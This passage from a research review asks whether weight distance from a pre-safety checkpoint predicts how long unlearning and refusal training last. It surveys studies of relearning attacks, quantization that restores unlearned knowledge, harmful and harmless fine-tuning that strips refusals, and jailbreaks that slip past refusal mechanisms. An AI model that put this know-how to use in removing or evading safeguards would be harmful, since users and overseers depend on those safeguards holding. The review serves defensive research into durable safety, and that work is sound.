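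Unlearning is designed to change the model's weights only slightly. Standard benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for pretraining an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the training term that preserves behavior on the retain set limits the changes further. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also attributes unlearning's failure under four-bit quantization to weight updates smaller than the quantization step.

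The effect of rounding depends on how far each weight moves relative to the rounding step, so total distance is only a rough guide even here. Changing a million weights by 0.001 each gives the same total distance as changing a single weight by 1. With a step of 0.1, nearly all of the million weights would round to the same values as before the change, while the single weight would round to a different one.

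Zhang and colleagues' remedy raises the learning rate at least fivefold and updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. With NPO and an ordinary training loss on the retain set, this reduced the four-bit reproduction score from 66.0 to 0.0, but knowledge of the retained material also fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, the remedy cut a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2, so larger changes again harmed performance outside the forget set.

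Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers did not recover forgotten images when their weights were rounded, but many recovered them almost completely when fine-tuned. Resistance to rounding is therefore weak evidence of resistance to training. The researchers suspect that language models are more vulnerable to rounding because unlearning spreads its changes over many more weights.

### Distilling into a fresh or damaged network

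Distillation produces a model far from the original weights by training a new network. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* first unlearns a capability with a standard method, then trains a randomly initialised network of the same architecture to imitate the unlearned model. The new network keeps none of the old weights, in which the capability could remain.

The researchers tested this on small language models. Some had learned English and Korean, and others had learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The researchers removed Korean from the first group and multiplication and division from the second. The fresh networks relearned the removed material much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases about as slowly as networks trained on filtered data.

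Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it, a method that they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the model intact, and setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 gives a completely new one. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained tasks, or until it has seen the pretraining data once.

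Damaging the model more made the unlearning more durable but required more repair. The benefit appeared at $\alpha=0.2$ for Korean and grew roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, while arithmetic required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched training on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute.

Distance grows with $\alpha$, so these results resemble those of Siddiqui and colleagues. Varying the noise scale $\beta$ helps to separate the effect of distance from that of damage. If $N$ is about as long as the weight vector, raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 moves the damaged model about 40% further at any given $\alpha$. For most values of $\alpha$, this barely changed durability. Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. How much the old weights contribute to the starting point seems to matter more than the distance travelled, although the researchers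 didn't report distances after the repair.

UNDO did less well on a more realistic task. When tested on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The repair step used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, which the researchers think was too little. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could unlearn first, making the unlearning more durable at little added cost.

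### Less recovery after longer training, but a faster rise

Siddiqui and colleagues found that networks further from the original model recovered less unlearned material. This can be consistent with Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more safety training lost it faster, even though more training usually moves a model further from the original. Ji and colleagues measured behaviour rather than weight distance, and a model could lose its safety training faster but still recover less unlearned material overall.

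One set of runs by Siddiqui and colleagues shows both patterns. To make networks unlearn the forget set, they trained them on the retain set while shrinking the weights. They varied the number of passes, then applied the same relearning attack to each network. Accuracy on the forget set was 100% before unlearning took effect, so the last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that the attack recovered.

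| Passes of unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten images | After relearning | Rise | Share regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 4.8 points | 87% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 15.9 points | 71% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% | 22.2 points | 55% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 24.4 points | 42% |

After the same amount of relearning, the model that was unlearned longest had gained the most accuracy, which looks like rebound. But it still had the lowest final accuracy and had regained the smallest share of what it had lost, which suggests durability. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) also found that results depend on how recovery is measured. It rates how accessible forgotten knowledge remains in an unlearned model. This rating had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps needed for recovery, but only +0.35 with the amount recovered.

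The follow-up training data also differ. Ji and colleagues trained safe models on unsafe answers, which directly reinforces the removed behaviour. Siddiqui and colleagues' retain set contains no answers about the forgotten images, so training on it can restore the model's knowledge of them only through weights shared with other images.

These differences don't explain why some of Ji and colleagues' models with more safe training ended up less safe than the others. In the unlearning runs above, longer training never reversed the final order. To compare the two cases directly, researchers could take models with different amounts of safety training, measure their distance from the pre-intervention checkpoint, and fine-tune one copy of each on unsafe answers and another on unrelated text. If the final order reversed only with the unsafe answers, the follow-up data would be the cause. If it reversed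 with both, distance would be a misleading sign of durable safety training, even if it predicted the recovery of unlearned images.

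## What predicts the loss of refusal and other safety behaviour?

Researchers can compare an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Refusal has no equivalent reference model, because a model trained without the safety examples is the pre-intervention checkpoint, and a model that never learned anything dangerous would have little to refuse. Researchers instead compare the attack success rate before and after follow-up training.

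### Removing knowledge and changing its use

An unlearned model has to recover or relearn information before it can give the old answer. A model that refuses still has the information and has learned when not to use it, so follow-up training only has to change when it refuses. Distance from the original may have protected Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers because moving the weights destroyed information, which safety training isn't meant to do.

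Much of the information a model could use to refuse seems to exist before safety training, which may not add much to it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates (2026)* trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe in OLMo-2-7B scored 0.907 in the base model, which had no safety training, and 0.946 in the aligned version on the same inputs.

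Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that harmless fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or 10,000 examples, after which it answered none of their harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each version on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca. Attack success rose to 85.7% for the version with 256 safety examples and 59.6% for the one with 10,000. Ten new safety examples brought both rates back to zero. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" instead cut them to 34.9% and 2.1%.

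The effect of the opening phrase is weaker evidence than it seems, because Qi and colleagues found that even a base model usually continues a refusal that someone else has started. Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, and those from the final layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would restore that preference wherever the damage was. The quick repair is more convincing, although it would help to know how much ten safety examples change a model that never had safety training.

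### A small change that acts on unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave an early and detailed account of how safety training redirects unsafe inputs in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with something to perform it on. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, as with "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb". Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a special token that stood for a refusal.

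They then examined how safety training had changed the weights. If $W$ is a weight matrix before safety training, $\Delta W$ the change and $a$ the incoming activation, the new output is

$$Wa+\Delta W a.$$

The added term was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that $W$ hardly used, so safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 models showed similar clusters. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) worked when their activations resembled those of safe inputs, because $\Delta W$ then barely acted on them.

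To test this explanation, Jain and colleagues set the weights to $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$, where $W$ is the earlier model's weights and $\Delta W$ is the change made by safety training. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the clusters moved apart while behaviour on safe inputs stayed much the same. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made models trained with the weakest safety method, ordinary supervised training, more resistant to jailbreaks without worsening their performance on safe inputs.

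These experiments used hostile prompts rather than follow-up training, but the formula suggests two ways follow-up training could remove refusals. It could cancel $\Delta W$, which would move the weights back toward the pre-intervention checkpoint. It could also leave $\Delta W$ in place and either change the activations that reach it or change a later layer so that it overrides the output. The model would then behave as it did before safety training without its weights moving back.

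### The region in which safety holds

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and tested whether each altered model still refused 80 harmful requests. Small changes left safety intact, but beyond a certain distance it collapsed almost at once, while scores on tests of ability declined gradually. They call the safe region a safety basin. Safety also stayed level near the chat model on the straight line between the weights of the Llama-2 base model and its chat version.

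The VISAGE score is a model's safety margin (100% minus attack success), averaged over random changes to the weights of up to half their size. It was 85.3 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 73.3 for Vicuna-7B. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 answered 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89.2%. After 100 examples, they answered 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score stayed safer, as predicted, but the gaps are small, there are only two models, and Llama-2 was slightly safer before this training. The score also depends on the system prompt, not just the weights. Removing the prompt from one Mistral model lowered its score from 74.1 to 20.8.

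Training doesn't move weights at random, which limits what such a map can predict. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse (2026)* works out what would follow if it did. For a random step of length $r$ in a model with $n$ weights, the expected damage is about

$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(F)}{n},$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}(F)$ adds up the curvature in every direction. If safety depended on 1,000 directions out of eight billion, a random step would put on average one eight-millionth of its squared length into them. Harmless fine-tuning would then almost never affect refusals. It often does, so at least one assumption must be wrong: that updates are random, or that the curvature stays fixed during training.

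Guo and colleagues found that after 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpest curvature for refusals in part of the final layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. This increase could be a result of losing refusals rather than a cause, because their measure is close to zero when a model is certain to refuse and rises as it becomes less certain.

### Sideways, not back

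Harmful fine-tuning can make a model unsafe without moving it back toward its pre-alignment checkpoint. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and found that the weights moved almost at right angles to the line from the unaligned to the aligned model. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.0006, where −1 would mean going straight back. The model stayed safe over long distances along that line but lost safety quickly when it moved in the harmful direction.

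Fine-tuning that moves a model at a right angle to the direction of its pre-safety checkpoint takes it further from that checkpoint. If the model starts 10 units away and moves 3 units at a right angle, it ends about 10.4 units away, even if it has become less safe. Distance measured after fine-tuning can therefore wrongly suggest that safety behaviour survived. A near-zero cosine between the movement and the direction of the checkpoint may also mean little, since almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A few important weights could return to their earlier values without noticeably changing the overall cosine.

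Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked for movement toward a harmful model. They fine-tuned one copy of an aligned model on harmful answers to get a "danger" direction, and trained another copy with DPO on safety preferences to get a "safety" direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 harmless examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, two general instruction datasets. In all six runs, the models moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

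In the Qwen run on Dolly, the first 6 units of drift along the danger direction lowered the safety score only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1, as expected near the edge of a basin. The same movement can therefore affect safety differently depending on where the model already is. Part of the overlap between the harmless runs and the danger direction may also come from the training method, because both used supervised fine-tuning while the safety direction used DPO. Adding a direction built from supervised training on other harmless answers would help settle this.

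*RefusalGuard (2026)* measures drift in activations by how strongly harmful prompts still activate the directions that carried refusals in the aligned model. It estimates those directions again after fine-tuning to distinguish a shift in activations from a change in the refusal directions themselves. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct (2025)* questions whether safety has its own directions, citing earlier studies in which freezing the weights that seemed responsible for safety did not preserve it.

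### Which training examples do the damage

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tests whether examples that produce large gradients in the aligned model do more harm. It selected 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples in three ways, fine-tuned two models on each selection, and measured how far their outputs were from those of the pretrained and aligned models.

| Training examples | Attack success: Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | KL from pretrained: Qwen | Llama | KL from aligned: Qwen | Llama |
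| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Near the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The less safe models' outputs were also closer to the pretrained model's, which the paper takes as support for elasticity. But these distances were measured after fine-tuning, so they don't show that a model's distance before fine-tuning would have predicted its loss of safety.

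The examples with the largest gradients were mostly classification and short factual questions. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with gradients near the median. The models may have lost refusals partly by learning to give short answers. In a longer experiment where Qwen learned four tasks in turn, capping the gradients to limit the size of each update lowered average attack success only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while choosing examples with gradients near the median lowered it to 10.2%.

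The paper also looks for movement back toward the pretrained weights. Among the last-layer weights that alignment had changed most, larger gradients lined up better with the direction from the aligned to the pretrained model. The correlations were modest, from 0.18 to 0.41, and there were none in the middle layers. A bigger problem is that training moves weights against the gradient, so under the paper's own definitions, a gradient that lines up with this direction moves the weights away from the pretrained model.

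Wang and colleagues compared more ways of ranking examples. Their own score measures how much further an example's update points in the danger direction than in the safety direction. They sorted each dataset into five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate model on each group. The table gives attack success for Qwen3-8B on Dolly.

| Ranking by | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
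| Danger minus safety direction | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Reward model's safety rating | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Activation similarity (LARF) | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Gradient outliers (Self-Inf-N) | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Gradient similarity (Bi-Anchor) | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |

The directional score put the groups in the right order in 10 of 12 tests. Scores from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model also correctly ordered the groups for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, a reward model that simply rates the safety of each example separated the riskiest and safest groups nearly as well, by 44 points on average compared with 50 for the directional score.

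The gradient methods did poorly, which seems to conflict with the finding about gradient size, although neither method ranks by size alone. Another result from Wang and colleagues is more direct evidence. When they stopped correcting for the size of each update, short answers rose to the top of their ranking, and attack success in the supposedly riskiest group fell from 71.3% to 13.1%. Large gradients may identify a risky batch in one setting without being a reliable measure of risk.

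*Safety Offset Learning (2026)* suggests a more direct cause. It rewrote the prompts of 100 harmless Alpaca examples in four ways, each more likely than the last to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse, and kept the original answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four sets. Training on the prompts it tended to refuse damaged safety more, while training on the original prompts did almost no damage. Training a model to give a harmless answer to a prompt it tends to refuse in effect trains it not to refuse. The experiment used one random seed, but the answers were the same in every set, so their length and content can't explain the difference.

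### Moving further from the pre-safety checkpoint

None of these studies ranked models by their weight distance from the pre-safety checkpoint and checked whether the ranking predicted later safety loss. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it deliberately moved a safe model further from that checkpoint.

They first trained the Llama-2-7B base model with DPO on different amounts of preference data, then fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics. After fine-tuning, attack success was 33% with 22,500 preference examples and 15% with 65,600. More alignment training therefore made safety more durable, unlike in some of Ji and colleagues' runs, which used unsafe answers as the follow-up data. The pattern was less regular in Guo and colleagues' tests. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, attack success was 75.4% for the original Llama chat model, 85.7% with 256 extra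 safety examples and 59.6% with 10,000.

Perin and colleagues then split the weight change from alignment, $\Delta W$, into components ordered by size, and added 1.25 times the six largest to the aligned model:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+1.25\,\mathrm{Proj}_6(\Delta W).$$

This makes those components 2.25 times as long without any further training. The table shows attack success after different kinds of follow-up training.

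| Follow-up data | Aligned model | Moved further from the base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Training to adopt an obedient identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

Accuracy after the mathematics training hardly changed (36.5% compared with 37.1%), so the method did not work by preventing the model from learning. Perin and colleagues believe the method moved the model to a flatter region, where changes to the weights affect safety less.

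A larger safety margin could also explain the result. Suppose alignment raises the log-odds of refusing from −1 to 5, and stretching the whole change by a factor of 2.25 raises them to 12.5. The first model refuses 99.3% of harmful requests and the second nearly all of them, so a test with 100 requests could easily miss the difference. If follow-up training lowers both log-odds by 6, the first model refuses 27% and the second 99.8%. The extra distance helps in this example because it goes toward refusing, and moving equally far in a direction unrelated to refusal would not help.

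*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability (2026)* used a small LoRA update to add safety to a model whose refusals had been removed. Fine-tuning one such model on 400 harmless conversations then raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83, while Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the further training overrode the small update. The evidence is ambiguous because the Instruct model also had different and probably much broader safety training.

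### What else changes with distance

Stronger safety training usually changes several things at once. In Guo and colleagues' study, training a Llama model on 10,000 safety examples lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 63.1% before any follow-up training. The safety training presumably also moved the weights further and made refusals more confident. If such a model keeps more of its safety behaviour after follow-up training, the distance its weights moved is only one possible reason.

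A damaged model can also look safer. After 5,000 Alpaca examples instead of 100, the version with 256 safety examples scored 30.6% on the knowledge test, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 74.8%, perhaps because it was less able to write a harmful answer. Whether damage makes a model look safer depends on how its answers are judged. A language model judge may correctly label gibberish harmless, while the keyword check that Peng and colleagues used counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. They did confirm that their unsafe models still wrote fluently.

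Even a broad set of safety tests can miss a loss of refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested publicly shared models derived from a one-billion-parameter Llama model on five sets of harmful requests. A model whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original chat model, while one fine-tuned on safety data scored 14.2 points below. The reported average loss of 4.9 points includes the base model, which had not been instruction-trained. Without it, the average is 3.1 points.

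The choice of follow-up training can outweigh all of this. With the same 100 Alpaca examples, attack success on Guo and colleagues' original Llama model reached 75.4% when they trained every weight and 2.4% when they used LoRA. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attack success on Qwen3-8B ranged from 1.1% to 84.2% depending on which 1,000 Dolly examples they used. Comparing distances across studies that used different follow-up training would therefore be of little use.

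### A fair test

A fair test would start with instruction-tuned models from several families, saved just before safety training. Researchers would train several safe versions of each model on the same safety data, using pull and push terms of different strengths to vary how far the weights move. They would keep only versions that match in attack success, general ability and how often they refuse harmless requests. The versions should also match in average log-odds of refusing, because versions with the same attack success rate can still favour refusal by very different margins.

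Each version would then get the same neutral follow-up training, with the same settings and order of examples. Encyclopedia text without requests or answers might work, if it doesn't change how often the pre-safety checkpoint refuses. A second set of copies could train on unsafe answers, to compare with Ji and colleagues' results. Researchers should record how quickly the refusal rate falls and its final value.

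Matching scores can't rule out every kind of damage, so the test also needs a control that stays close to the pre-safety checkpoint but has lost some general ability, for instance because researchers set a few important weights to zero. If this control keeps its refusals as well as the distant versions do, damage could explain why theirs last. A copy with its hidden neurons reordered would check the distance measure itself, since it should lose refusals at the same rate as the original despite being far from it.

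In the last step, researchers would estimate how safety loss relates to distance in some model families, dividing each distance by the size of the model's weights, and use that relation to predict safety loss in untested families. Distance would have to improve on simpler predictors, such as the starting log-odds of refusing or the VISAGE score. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 30 independent models, and several versions of the same base model count as fewer because they are not fully independent.
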